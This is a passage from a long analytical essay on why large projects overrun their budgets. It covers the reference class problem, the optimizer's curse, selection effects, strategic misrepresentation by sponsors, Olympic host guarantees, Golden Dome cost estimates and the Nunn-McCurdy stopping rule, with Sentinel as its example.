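Managers who say that nothing compares with their project are almost always wrong, but it can be hard to decide which past cases to compare it with. Any project shares some features with one set of cases and other features with another, and the two sets can have very different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn described it in the 19th century, and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it affects every major theory of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. On Hájek's view, a tram project has one probability of overrunning given that it is a rail project and another given that it is a rail project with a finished design, but it has no probability of overrunning apart from such conditions. More data makes each of these probability estimates more precise but doesn't settle which one to use.

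Choosing a reference class takes judgement, and sincere people can disagree about it. An Olympic host that compared itself only with recent Summer Games in cities that already had most of the venues would have only two or three cases. When overruns have fat tails, an average of so few cases is nearly useless for forecasting.

TIE defended its Edinburgh budget by claiming, in effect, that its tram was an unusually well-prepared project. Such projects should overrun less, but TIE had no data on a set of them, and its own tram turned out not to be one.

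The same freedom lets a sponsor choose a reference class because it gives a low uplift. Paris built so little from scratch for the 2024 Games that it could have presented them as a small building programme, which would have cut the typical overrun in its class from 118% to 36%. An outsider who heard only that argument would have found it hard to refute, because it was partly true. It is safer to fix the reference class before anyone knows what uplift it implies, or to publish the uplifts from several plausible classes and make the sponsor justify choosing the lowest.

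Even a project without precedent can sometimes be compared with past ones. A Swedish official once asked Flyvbjerg to help estimate the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear power plants and storing the waste. Flyvbjerg declined at first, because no country had yet decommissioned a whole fleet of reactors as planned work. The official had noticed that his consultants' report put the risk of overrun below that of ordinary roads and railways, and he proposed using the record for roads and railways as a minimum, because a job nobody had done before could hardly be less risky. Sweden adopted the approach. The minimum did not identify the right class of comparable projects, but it showed that the consultants' estimate of the risk was too low under any sensible choice of class.

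### The optimizer's curse

A small example shows how large an overrun selection can produce without bias. Suppose a sponsor has ten designs for the same bridge, each with a true cost of 100, but knows only their estimated costs. The estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average, but have a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of them fall between 80 and 120. The sponsor builds the design with the lowest estimate.

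Each estimate has an even chance of being below 100. The chance that all ten are above 100 is one in 1,024, so the lowest is almost certain to be too low. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that a single estimate falls below *x*, and the errors are independent, then

P(lowest estimate > *x*) = [1 − *F*(*x*)]^10

If the errors follow a bell curve, the average of this distribution is 1.54 standard deviations below the true cost. The expected lowest estimate is therefore 100 − 1.54 × 20, or about 69. The bridge costs 100 whichever design the sponsor picks, so it overruns by 100 ÷ 69 − 1, or about 45%. The sponsor could have seen from the other nine estimates that the estimators were right on average, but has discarded those designs.

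James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The option that looks best tends to be one whose estimate erred in its favour. It is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it. The optimizer's curse grows with the number of options, though each extra option adds less than the one before. The table applies the multiples reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) to the bridge.

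| Designs compared | Expected lowest estimate | Overrun on a true cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 89 | 13% |
| 3 | 83 | 20% |
| 5 | 77 | 30% |
| 10 | 69 | 45% |

The result holds even if the designs are not equally good or the errors are not bell-shaped. Let *A* be the design with the lowest estimate and *B* the design that is truly cheapest, which may be the same one. *A* costs at least as much as *B*, and its estimate is no higher, so the gap (true cost minus estimate) is at least as large for *A* as for *B*. *B* was not picked by its estimate, so its average gap is zero. The average gap for *A* is therefore at least zero, and it is above zero whenever the estimates could lead the sponsor to choose a more expensive design.

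The curse is weaker when the options really differ in value, because the best one is then chosen on merit more often. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When neighbouring values are one standard deviation of the estimates apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and should expect a disappointment of 0.54 standard deviations. When they are two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. The original 2006 paper put the disappointments at only 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, which made the curse seem to fade faster than it does.

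Shared errors weaken the curse too. If the cost estimates for ten designs all use the same wrong price for steel, they share that error, and choosing between them adds little further bias. If all the estimates err by exactly the same amount, the curse disappears. So it should be weaker when one team estimates all the options than when rival teams each estimate their own.

### Shrinking the estimates

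A sponsor can remove the curse by trusting each estimate less, to a degree that depends on how noisy it is. Smith and Winkler's method is Bayesian. It starts from a belief about what projects of this kind cost and updates that belief with the estimate. If true costs in the class vary around a mean *m* with standard deviation *τ*, and estimates vary around the true cost with standard deviation *σ*, the corrected estimate is

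corrected estimate = *w* × estimate + (1 − *w*) × *m*, where *w* = *τ*² ÷ (*τ*² + *σ*²)

The weight *w* is close to one when projects differ a lot and estimates are accurate, so the corrected figure stays near the estimate. As estimates get noisier and projects more alike, *w* falls close to zero and the corrected figure moves most of the way to the class mean.

In the bridge example, the designs have the same true cost, so *τ* and *w* are both zero. Every corrected estimate is 100, and the sponsor expects no overrun and has no reason to prefer any design on cost. If true costs also varied, with a standard deviation of 20, the estimates would spread more widely and the lowest of the ten would average about 56. The weight *w* would be one half, so the corrected estimate would be about 78, which is also what the chosen design would cost on average. A sponsor who had budgeted 56 would overrun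 by almost 40%.

The correction works because the corrected figure is already the average true cost of designs with that estimate, so choosing the design with the lowest figure doesn't make it wrong. If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them changes the budget but not the order of the designs. If some are noisier than others, the order can change, because a very low figure from a rough sketch moves further toward the average than a fairly low figure from a finished design.

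The formula is only as good as the values used for *m* and *τ*. A sponsor who believed that the ten bridge designs differed with a standard deviation of 20, when they were identical, would correct 69 to about 85 and still overrun by 18%. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that this kind of analysis is sensitive to the starting belief, arguably more so after selection. Ben-Haim asks where a decision maker should get the probabilities. For a public project, the natural source is a reference class, so the sponsor again faces the problem of choosing one.

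Reference class forecasting is a rougher version of the same idea. It increases a project's budget by an uplift based on cost overruns in similar finished projects. Those projects had also won a competition for funds, so the uplift covers the usual effect of selection as well as optimism and any deceit. Planners can apply it without knowing how much each contributed. It would be too small for a project chosen from an unusually large number of proposals.

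### How much selection explains

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors expected honest errors to scatter evenly around zero. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) proved in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that this need not be true among finished projects. In their model, a government observes a noisy but unbiased forecast of each project's payoff and is more likely to build those with higher forecasts. If the forecasts influence its choices at all, the projects it builds will fall short of their forecasts on average. The shortfall grows as competition gets stricter, so a government that responds to overruns by demanding a higher benefit-cost ratio will widen the gap between forecast and outcome.

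To estimate the size of the effect, they took 461 road and rail schemes that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and let a simulated planner choose the 100 schemes with the best apparent ratio of benefit to cost. The chosen schemes overran by about 15% on average when the errors were about 30% (one standard deviation), and by about 30% when the errors were 50%. In another run, the planner could choose only one scheme in ten, and errors of 40% led to an average overrun of almost 40%, as bad as the real record for rail.

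The effect of selection is therefore large enough to matter, but this does not show that it caused the real overruns. Eliasson and Fosgerau assumed the size of the errors, because nobody knows what the rejected schemes would have cost. They say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, since promoters may still be misstating costs. They also show that picking projects by benefit-cost ratio remains much better than picking at random, even when the forecasts are very noisy.

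Data on benefits partly test the selection explanation, and the data on roads fit it badly. In the data that Flyvbjerg published in 2006, half of all road traffic forecasts were wrong by more than 20%. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 30%, and in the Swedish simulation errors of that size led to benefits about 15% below forecast. But the real roads carried 9.5% more traffic than forecast on average. Either governments paid little attention to traffic forecasts when they chose roads, or planners' forecasts were too low to begin with. Eliasson and Fosgerau cite studies that found benefit-cost ratios had little or no influence on which projects governments choose. They think costs almost always influence the choice, because money is scarce, so selection could still explain part of the cost overruns.

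Eliasson and Fosgerau also propose, but do not run, a test of their model that needs data only on finished projects. If selection is at work, and forecasts equal the true payoff plus random error, the forecasts should be most inflated for the projects that turned out worst. Optimism that was equally strong for all projects would not produce this pattern.

The Olympics offer another way to separate the mechanisms, because the number of bidders has varied. If a single city bids and gets the Games whatever its estimate, the model predicts that an honest bid would be too high as often as too low. In practice some selection remains. A city whose consultants happened to produce a low figure is more likely to bid and less likely to drop out. Its planners then choose between venue designs, and each choice adds a small bias because it tends to favor designs whose costs were underestimated. So the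 model predicts smaller overruns, but not zero, for Games without rival bidders.

Selection between cities is also a weak explanation for the Olympic record as a whole. Suppose five cities with equal true costs bid every time and the International Olympic Committee (IOC) always took the lowest bid. The cities' estimates would need a standard deviation of about 47% of the true cost to produce the median overrun of 118%. The IOC does not award the Games to the lowest bidder, so the errors would have to be even larger.

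Paris is the nearest thing to a recent test. Hamburg, Rome and Budapest withdrew from the contest for 2024, and in 2017 the IOC gave the 2024 Games to Paris and the 2028 Games to Los Angeles, the only other city left. Although the IOC rejected neither city, the estimated overrun for Paris was close to the median for all Games. However, Paris had prepared its bid while it still had rivals, and a single case proves little when extreme overruns are this common. Brisbane, which the IOC chose for 2032 with no other city on the ballot, will provide a second case.

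## Who gains from a low forecast and who pays for the error

Optimism and selection can make forecasts too low even when everyone wants accurate ones. But the people who prepare a forecast often gain from a low one, because it wins them a grant, a contract or the Olympic Games, and somebody else pays when the true cost emerges. They therefore have a motive for strategic misrepresentation, which includes overstating benefits as well as understating costs.

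### What forecasters have admitted

The best direct evidence comes from Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar who interviewed officials, consultants and planners about transit projects and published the results in 1986 and 1990. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, 2005) retells some of their stories. In one, a county supervisor asked a young planner how many people would use a light-rail extension to a railway station. She estimated two to three thousand a day. He told her to redo the work and show twelve to fifteen thousand, which he thought the county needed to win a federal grant. When she refused, he asked her boss to replace her with someone who would revise the figures.

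Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi heard similar accounts in Britain in 2004. A planner at a local transport authority said planners often know a budget is too low but find it hard to tell the politicians, who know that high costs reduce the chance of national funding. Another interviewee compared approval to passing a test: "You are in, when you are in." Consultants admitted that their appraisals focused more on benefits than costs, and said their clients had wanted this.

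These admissions are credible because they embarrass the people making them. But they are better evidence of what those planners did than of how common the practice is. Neither study interviewed a random sample, so Wachs's interviews can't support his claim of "nearly universal abuse."

Flyvbjerg tried to close that gap by ruling out optimism as the main cause. In 2005 he argued that forecasts had not improved in 70 years, and that professionals who were merely optimistic would have learned from their mistakes. But forecasters learn only if someone shows them how their forecasts turned out, and a railway may open ten years after the estimate, when the forecaster has moved on. His argument also leaves out that projects with underestimated costs are more likely to be selected.

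In the early 2000s the US Federal Transit Administration, which helps pay for new transit lines, tried out a new measure of their benefits, calculated with software called Summit. The measure did little to clarify the benefits, but forecasts of passenger numbers became much more accurate. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* attributes the improvement to the reduced emphasis on those forecasts. If the earlier errors had been innocent, there is no obvious reason why they should have shrunk when the forecasts mattered less to a grant. But this explanation relies on interviews with 13 transit professionals, and forecasting also became more transparent in those years, so the weaker incentive may not account for all of the improvement.

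### Why a funder cannot just add the usual overrun

A funder who knows that bids are too low might raise them all by the usual overrun. Suppose two sponsors compete for one grant, and each project will really cost 100. The honest sponsor quotes 100 for a project with benefits worth 130, and the other quotes 60 for a project with benefits worth 105. The funder has learned that projects of this kind usually cost about 1.6 times the quote, so it raises the quotes to 160 and 96.

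| | Honest sponsor | Low-quoting sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Quote | 100 | 60 |
| Quote × 1.6 | 160 | 96 |
| Benefit | 130 | 105 |
| Net benefit on the corrected figures | −30 | 9 |
| Net benefit in reality | 30 | 5 |

The funder rejects the better project because its sponsor gave an honest forecast. That sponsor would also have lost without the uplift, since the uncorrected net benefit is 30 for its project and 45 for the other. The uplift doesn't improve the choice, but it does improve the budget, because the funder now sets aside 96 instead of 60 for a project that costs 100.

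The honest sponsor will probably quote less next time, since a quote of 62.5 becomes 100 after the uplift. A more ambitious sponsor who expects the uplift can quote 37.5 and make its project appear to cost 60. If the funder responds with a higher uplift, sponsors can cut their quotes again, until the quotes are too low for anyone to believe.

Sponsors understate costs by different proportions, so a uniform uplift can leave projects in the wrong order. The rail projects in Flyvbjerg's data overran by 44.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 38.4 percentage points. A project one standard deviation better than average overran by about 6%, and one that was one standard deviation worse overran by about 83%. An uplift of 45% would be much too large for the first and much too small for the second.

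Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, calls the result "survival of the unfittest": other things being equal, the projects that look best on paper are those that understate their costs the most. Other things are rarely equal, but the sponsor who understates most still has an advantage.

To avoid rewarding that sponsor, the funder has to know something about each sponsor. It could check the sponsor's earlier forecasts against the results, but a city that builds one tram line has no earlier forecasts. It could hire an outsider to make a separate estimate, as the Scottish Parliament did with Arup, though the outsider may depend on the sponsor for the details. Or it could make the sponsor pay for the error.

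### The Olympic guarantee

All 23 Olympic Games with usable data cost more than the bid, even though the host's contract with the International Olympic Committee (IOC) should give bidders a reason to estimate carefully. The host city and its government must guarantee to cover every overrun, a commitment that Budzier and Flyvbjerg describe as non-negotiable.

The guarantee does not keep bids realistic because the people who write them do not pay for overruns. Politicians, sports officials and business leaders gain prestige or contracts if their city wins, while taxpayers pay the bill years later. London, for example, won its bid in 2005 and staged the Games in 2012. The IOC chooses the host city but pays nothing towards an overrun, so it has little reason to reject a budget for being too low.

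Flyvbjerg and his co-authors call an Olympic host's commitment to cover cost overruns the "Blank Check Syndrome", because the host agrees to pay before anyone knows the amount. Budzier and Flyvbjerg calculate that the bid budget covers, on average, 38% of the final cost. The average is sensitive to a few extreme overruns, such as Montreal's. At the median overrun of 118%, the bid would cover about 46%.

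A host also has fewer ways to save money than most builders. It can't postpone the opening ceremony, and it has promised to stage a fixed list of events. When something goes wrong, its only option is usually to spend more. Two months before the 2016 Games, the governor of Rio de Janeiro declared a state of emergency to use money reserved for disasters.

The guarantee makes some sense, because the host runs the construction and would have less reason to control costs if the IOC shared the bill. But the IOC's requirements affect the cost too, and if it had to pay even a tenth of any overrun, it would have a reason to question low bids. At present, overruns hurt it only indirectly, when cities withdraw their bids, as three of the five candidates for 2024 did.

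Edinburgh had a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. The council had to pay any excess, which protected the Scottish government, but TIE's staff, who produced the estimate, did not have to pay any of it.

### Rescue, sunk costs and lock-in

Around 1980 the Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term "soft budget constraint" to describe state-owned firms in socialist economies, which overspent because they expected the state to cover their losses. Project sponsors are often in the same position. A government may declare that it will not pay more, but the sponsor knows that the government is unlikely to abandon a half-built bridge.

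A government's threat to stop funding a project that goes over budget is hard to make believable, even if the government acts sensibly at every step. Suppose a finished railway is worth 90 to the government and an unfinished one is worth nothing. The railway will cost 100, but its sponsor quotes 60. The government would refuse if the sponsor quoted the true cost. Once the builders have spent 10, finishing costs another 90, which is exactly what the railway is worth, and each further payment makes finishing a better deal than stopping. When the original 60 runs out, the government can either pay another 40 for a railway worth 90 or have nothing to show for its money. It pays, and ends up having spent 100 on something worth 90.

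Economists advise people to ignore sunk costs, the money they have already spent and can't recover. The funder in this example follows that advice and still loses, because the sponsor relied on the funder to ignore sunk costs. The funder's mistake was approving the project. After that, it could have avoided the loss only by discovering the true cost almost immediately or by having committed in advance to stop.

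People often behave worse than the funder in the example. They keep paying for a project even when finishing it would cost more than the result is worth, partly because stopping would mean admitting a mistake. Researchers call this escalation of commitment. It often begins with lock-in, when sponsors settle on one design so early that nobody examines the alternatives properly. When the cost rises, they may have no other plan to switch to.

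*A Desire Named Streetcar* (Pickrell 1992) compared rail forecasts in eight American cities with what later happened. Local officials had these forecasts when they chose rail over other options. They often revised them afterwards to show higher costs and fewer passengers, but "in no case did they reconsider" the choice. This suggests that lock-in can be strong, and that a better forecast after the decision comes too late. The study did not cover cities that considered rail and declined it, so it cannot show how often an unfavorable forecast stops a project before that point.

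Some politicians count on low estimates to get projects approved. In 2013 Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote a newspaper column about a new transport terminal there that was about $300m over budget. He said that "we always knew" the first estimate was far below the real cost, and that this was also true of other large projects. "If people knew the real cost from the start, nothing would ever be approved," he wrote. He advised starting to dig a hole and making it so big that there was no alternative to finding the money to fill it. Planners had told researchers similar things in private, but few politicians have said them publicly, and Brown did so only after leaving office.

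Long projects also protect the people who approve them. Edinburgh's councillors were elected in May 2007, voted for the tram that December, and faced the voters again in 2012, two years before it opened. The average major American weapons program takes about three presidential terms to deliver anything usable. A politician who approves a low forecast can announce the project, perhaps break ground, and leave the bill to a successor. If the successor complains, the project's supporters can point out how much the government has already spent.

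### What forecasts do besides inform

Wachs concluded that planners present forecasts to the public as a way to decide whether to build something, but use them to secure public money for projects they already favour. On this view, a low estimate succeeds if it wins the money, so criticising it as inaccurate overlooks its purpose.

Large projects also need a coalition, and a forecast can help hold one together. Flyvbjerg lists the likely members: engineers who want to build something new, politicians who want to open it, and contractors, unions, landowners and bankers who will earn money from it. Each can support the project more comfortably if an official document gives it a good benefit-cost ratio. Raising the cost estimate halfway through threatens the coalition, which helps explain why TIE's risk manager worried that a larger allowance would alarm the funders.

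Forecasts can also let politicians shift blame to their staff. One planner told Wachs that he had reluctantly and repeatedly lowered the cost forecast and raised the passenger forecast to please a local politician competing for a federal grant. When the finished project cost more and carried fewer people than forecast, reporters asked the politician to explain. He replied that it was not his fault, because he had had to rely on his staff's forecasts and they seemed to have made a big mistake.

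Robin Hanson, an economist who has long urged companies to run internal betting markets on their own projects, argued in 2011 that organisations care less about accurate forecasts than they claim. Managers who champion a project need supporters and don't want a late, gloomier forecast to scare those supporters off. They also avoid creating a record of respected colleagues doubting the project, because people look for someone to blame after a failure. If Hanson is right, organisations will avoid forecasts that anyone can later check and score.

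The main evidence for this cynical explanation is that few organisations have adopted betting markets or score their forecasts in any other way. Less cynical explanations are that betting markets need enough informed traders and can leak confidential plans, and that scoring forecasts takes years when projects take years. But these difficulties don't explain why ministries that already know their forecasts and final costs so rarely publish a comparison for each forecasting team.

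### Two prices for Golden Dome

The American missile defence programme now called Golden Dome shows how hard it can be to check a forecast when its owner controls the details. President Donald Trump ordered it in January 2025. That May he said it would cost $175bn and be fully working before his term ends in January 2029. The programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, has since raised the estimate to $185bn to pay for more space systems.

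The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that prepares estimates for Congress, put the cost at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, in 2026 dollars, in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026). That is more than six times the official figure.

The two estimates differ in scope. CBO estimated the cost of a system it designed itself, based on the president's order, because the Pentagon had not disclosed its own design. It described the result as "one illustrative approach", according to AP (2026). DefenseScoop's *CBO estimates Golden Dome-like missile shield could cost $1.2T over 2 decades* (2026) notes that the official figure also covers a shorter period and may leave out some kinds of spending.

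Running costs explain little of the difference, because just over $1 trillion of CBO's total is for developing and buying the system. About 70% of that is for interceptors in orbit. CBO thinks it would take 7,800 satellites to shoot down ten intercontinental missiles shortly after launch. Guetlein has told Congress that he will not build this layer if it proves unaffordable. CBO's figure for developing and buying the rest would be a little over $300bn, still much more than $185bn.

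Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate* (2026) quotes Guetlein's objection that outsiders "take what we've done in the past and multiply it forward". This fairly describes an outside view, which he rejects for the familiar reason that his project is different. He may have a point, because newer technology could be cheaper. According to Breaking Defense (2026), he told a conference that CBO was "not necessarily wrong" but was estimating something he was not building. CBO's estimates are also unsettled. In 2025 it put the space-based parts at up to $542bn, and a year later it put the orbiting interceptors alone at $720bn.

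Guetlein has not published a design that anyone could cost. He said in May that CBO had never asked what he was building and that the threat from foreign intelligence was too high to reveal much. CBO would not comment on whether it had asked. Novelly (2026) reports in *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* that the Golden Dome office first briefed CBO in late September, more than four months after the estimate and five days before a Senate hearing. Without a published design, nobody can show that $185bn is too low. The office could also stay within that sum by building less, and nobody outside it could measure how much it had left out.

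Politicians can also gain from quoting the higher figure, although CBO has no contract to win by producing it. Senator Jeff Merkley, a Democrat who calls the project a giveaway to defence contractors, requested the estimate, and the programme's Republican supporters complain that opponents will use it to attack the programme. The estimate's political usefulness doesn't show whether it is right.

The Pentagon was in a similar position in 2000, when the government was planning a smaller national missile defence. For months the only cost it gave was the $12.7bn it had budgeted for 1999 to 2005. Official estimates that appeared that April were nearly three to five times as high, according to Boese (2000), in *Official Projections of NMD Costs Rise by Billions*, but they covered longer periods, and one covered a larger system. An agency can quote a low price without stating anything false by choosing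 a short period and a small first phase.

Congress has meanwhile approved about $24bn for Golden Dome through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass spending without the opposition's votes. For 2027, the administration asked for more than $17bn by the same route and only $400m from the Pentagon's regular budget. In November 2026 the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee cut the request. Its draft bill, summarised in the committee's *Defense, 2027*, instead provides $9.4bn in ordinary annual funding. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports the committee's stated worry that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme's success, so the cut is not good evidence that CBO's estimate changed anyone's mind. The full system is due in the 2030s, after Trump has left office.

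### The hiding hand

In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman gave a more respectable version of Brown's remark. He argued that planners who knew how difficult a project would be "probably would never have touched it", and that this would often be a loss. He thought planners also underestimate their own ability to solve problems, by a roughly similar amount, so they take on projects they would otherwise avoid and then find ways to complete them. Hirschman called this the principle of the Hiding Hand. The historian John Sawyer had made a similar case in the early 1950s about projects such as the Panama Canal and the Welland Canal in Canada, whose promoters had underestimated both the cost and the demand.

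Hirschman's idea pleased people who financed large projects. The head of the World Bank's economics department told him that he had partly relieved an unease that much of the world's development would never have happened if planners had used modern project techniques.

Flyvbjerg criticised the evidence for the principle. Hirschman had studied only 11 projects, and he told a colleague that he had deliberately emphasised unexpected successes. Sawyer had studied 10 to 15 and openly left out the failures. In 2016 Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested the principle on a much larger sample. They found that Hirschman's pattern was rare, and that projects with unexpectedly high costs usually also had disappointing benefits. They called this common case the malevolent hiding hand.

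The test refutes the principle as a general rule, but it doesn't rule out the weaker claim that some good projects begin only because somebody was wrong about the cost. Flyvbjerg's data count benefits in the first year of use, so they understate the value of a metro that reshapes a city over several decades. Counting benefits over a longer period might show that more projects were worthwhile, but it would not help a funder identify those projects in advance.

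The usual example is the Sydney Opera House, which went 1,400% over budget. According to Flyvbjerg, the state premier, Joe Cahill, deliberately misled parliament about the cost. Few Australians would now prefer that it had never been built, but Flyvbjerg argues that the quarrel over the overrun drove out the architect, Jørn Utzon, wrecked his career and deprived the world of whatever he would have built next. That loss cannot be measured. A simpler objection is that people remember the Opera House because it succeeded, and have forgotten most of the failures that began with the same kind of deception.

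Hirschman's defenders also have to show that good projects could not win approval at their real cost. Flyvbjerg points to a handful that kept to their budgets, including the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao and the high-speed railway from Paris to Lyon, but he concedes that projects that meet their targets for cost, time and benefits are too rare to study statistically. Low forecasts also keep good projects from being funded. The honest sponsor in the example above had a project worth 130 at a cost of 100, and lost the funding to a rival who quoted 60.

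## Rules that should stop failing weapons programs

A funder that fears it will end up rescuing a half-built project can adopt a stopping rule, which commits it in advance to stop paying once the cost passes a set level. The US Congress has tried to do this for major weapons. The Nunn-McCurdy Act, passed in 1982 and tightened in 2009, requires the secretary of defense to terminate a program whose cost has grown too much. But the secretary can waive this requirement by certifying that the program should continue, and the Pentagon has usually done so.

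### From report to stopping rule

The Nunn-McCurdy Act began as a reporting requirement. In the early 1980s the Black Hawk helicopter, the Patriot missile system and other weapons were running far over budget, and Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy wanted the Pentagon to tell Congress about such overruns. According to *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* by the Congressional Research Service, McCurdy assumed that the prospect of a bad reaction would make senior officials ask whether a program was still worth its new price. Senator John Tower was less hopeful and compared the reports to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks".

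The act measures cost per unit, in two ways:

program acquisition unit cost = (development + procurement + construction) ÷ units bought

procurement unit cost = procurement ÷ units bought

The Pentagon compares each figure with two baselines. The original baseline is normally the cost estimate at Milestone B, the decision to start full development. The current baseline is the latest approved revision of that estimate. Exceeding any one threshold is a breach.

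| Type of breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

Program managers report unit costs to their service's head of acquisition every quarter, and immediately if they suspect a breach. If the head of acquisition confirms the breach, the Pentagon must notify Congress within 45 days of the manager's report or the end of the quarter, explain the causes and name the people responsible. After a significant breach, the Pentagon doesn't have to do anything more.

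After a critical breach, the Pentagon must find the root cause, estimate the cost again, price the alternatives and work out which other programs would lose money. The secretary must then terminate the program or certify that it meets five conditions, which GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) lists:

- The program is essential to national security.
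- No cheaper alternative would provide acceptable capability.
- The new cost estimates are reasonable.
- The program has a higher priority than those that will lose money to it.
- Its managers can control further growth.

Certification existed before 2009, but that year Congress made termination the default and required a certified program to restructure, give up its most recent milestone approval and earn a new one. The Congressional Research Service calculated that 255 days could pass between a manager's first suspicion and the secretary's certification.

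### How often a breach ends a program

GAO counted 74 breaches between 1997 and 2009, 39 of them critical, in 47 of the 134 major programs of that period. The Pentagon declined to recertify only two programs, a naval missile defence system called Navy Area in 2001 and the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter in 2008. It also ended five others that had breached, but GAO could not tell whether the breach was the reason.

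The most quoted figure comes from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that wants a stricter law, and it does not quite match the Congressional Research Service's 2016 review. POGO's *Fact Sheet* reports that 37 major programs had breaches between 2007 and the review, and that only four were "terminated through Nunn-McCurdy". The review found 37 breaches in 31 programs, and 13 of the breaches were only significant, so they could not have triggered termination. It describes four terminations, but one of those programs, Navy Area, ended six years before the period began.

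The better figure is three terminations after 24 critical breaches, or one in eight. Even that may be too high, because one of the three is the VH-71 presidential helicopter, which GAO put among its unclear cases. Congress made termination the default in 2009. Two of the four terminations came before that change and two after, so it made no obvious difference.

Breaches have become rarer. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) lists 24 from 2012 to 2021, or 2.4 a year, compared with about 5.7 a year from 1997 to 2009. Half of the 24 were critical. Subtracting the breaches in the years that the 2016 review covered leaves about 16 from 2016 to 2021, seven of them critical.

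### Sentinel

The largest recent breach was by Sentinel, the Air Force's planned replacement for the Minuteman III intercontinental missile, which dates from 1970. The Air Force estimated in 2020 that the program would cost about $78bn. It had hoped to reuse much of the Minuteman infrastructure but found that much of it was too old or too expensive to upgrade.

On 18 January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel had a critical breach. Its unit cost had by then grown at least 37%, from $118m to at least $162m in 2020 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The review that followed found growth of 81%, for a total of about $141bn, for what the Pentagon called a "reasonably modified" program. The unmodified plan would have cost about $160bn, according to Defense-Aerospace's *GAO report shows Minuteman III may remain in service until 2050*.

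William LaPlante, the undersecretary of defense for acquisition, led the review of Sentinel and certified the program on 8 July 2024. He told reporters that the certification did "not indicate business as usual", Breaking Defense reported. He withdrew Sentinel's Milestone B approval, ordered the Air Force to restructure the program and expected a delay of several years.

In spring 2025 the Air Force changed the design again, deciding that building 450 new silos would be more effective than refurbishing the old ones, so the $141bn may not be the cost of the system it now plans. GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) calls the actual cost uncertain.

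The new cost estimate for Sentinel has been slow to arrive. In February 2026 a program official said the Pentagon would fully document the cost at the next Milestone B decision, due by the end of the year, according to Defense One's *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won't arrive until year's end* (2026). In April General Dale White, the Pentagon's head of Sentinel and other critical programs, told senators the estimate would be finished in the summer. In September it was still not ready, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*.

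In October the Air Force began another environmental review because it may have to buy land for up to 120 of the new silos, as Hadley (2026) reports in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*. On 5 December, almost 29 months after the certification, Sentinel still did not have its development approval, though an official said it was near, according to Wolfe (2026) in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*.

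Work on Sentinel has continued. By February 2026 the Air Force had taken an old silo out of service, and contractors were building prototypes of new ones and pouring concrete for command centres. The Pentagon asked for $4.6bn for the program in 2027. The law restricts new contracts until a program regains its approval, but the official who grants that approval can allow exceptions.

After a critical breach, the Pentagon can also replace the original baseline. If it sets the new baseline at $141bn and buys the same number of missiles, Sentinel's next critical breach would come at about $176bn, more than twice the 2020 estimate.

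### Why the waiver usually wins

The official who certifies a program works for the department that wants the weapon. LaPlante was responsible for approving Sentinel's progress, led its review and signed its certification. The one internal check is that the Pentagon's director of cost assessment must find the new estimate reasonable, but that director also reports to the secretary of defense and checks only the price.

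"Essential to national security" has no measurable test. The five conditions set no numerical threshold, and a military service is unlikely to have started a major weapon that it thought inessential. In February 2026, Admiral Rich Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, said of Sentinel that "it's not optional", a claim that no cost estimate could refute.

The condition about alternatives is less strict than it looks, because the department has usually let the alternatives lapse by the time of a breach. Of the 37 breaches from 2007 to 2015, 20 came after production had begun. By then the development money has been spent, and a new design would have to compete against only the remaining cost of the old one. Sentinel breached much earlier, so sunk costs explain less of that decision. The difficulty there was the age of the Minuteman. Air Force officials said in January 2024 that they saw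 no "viable" way to extend its life for the long term. Yet because Sentinel is delayed, the Air Force may have to operate the Minuteman until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. GAO warns that this carries real risks, so it does not prove the officials wrong, but it does show that whether an alternative exists depends heavily on what risks count as acceptable.

An alternative also has to meet the existing military requirement, so the review doesn't cover whether that requirement is too large. Representative John Garamendi, a Democrat who opposes Sentinel, complained of this in the Arms Control Association's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review* and wanted the Pentagon to consider whether the country needs as many land-based missiles as it has now. But the Pentagon could not have chosen a much smaller force on its own, because Congress has required at least 400 missiles on alert since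 its defence act for 2017.

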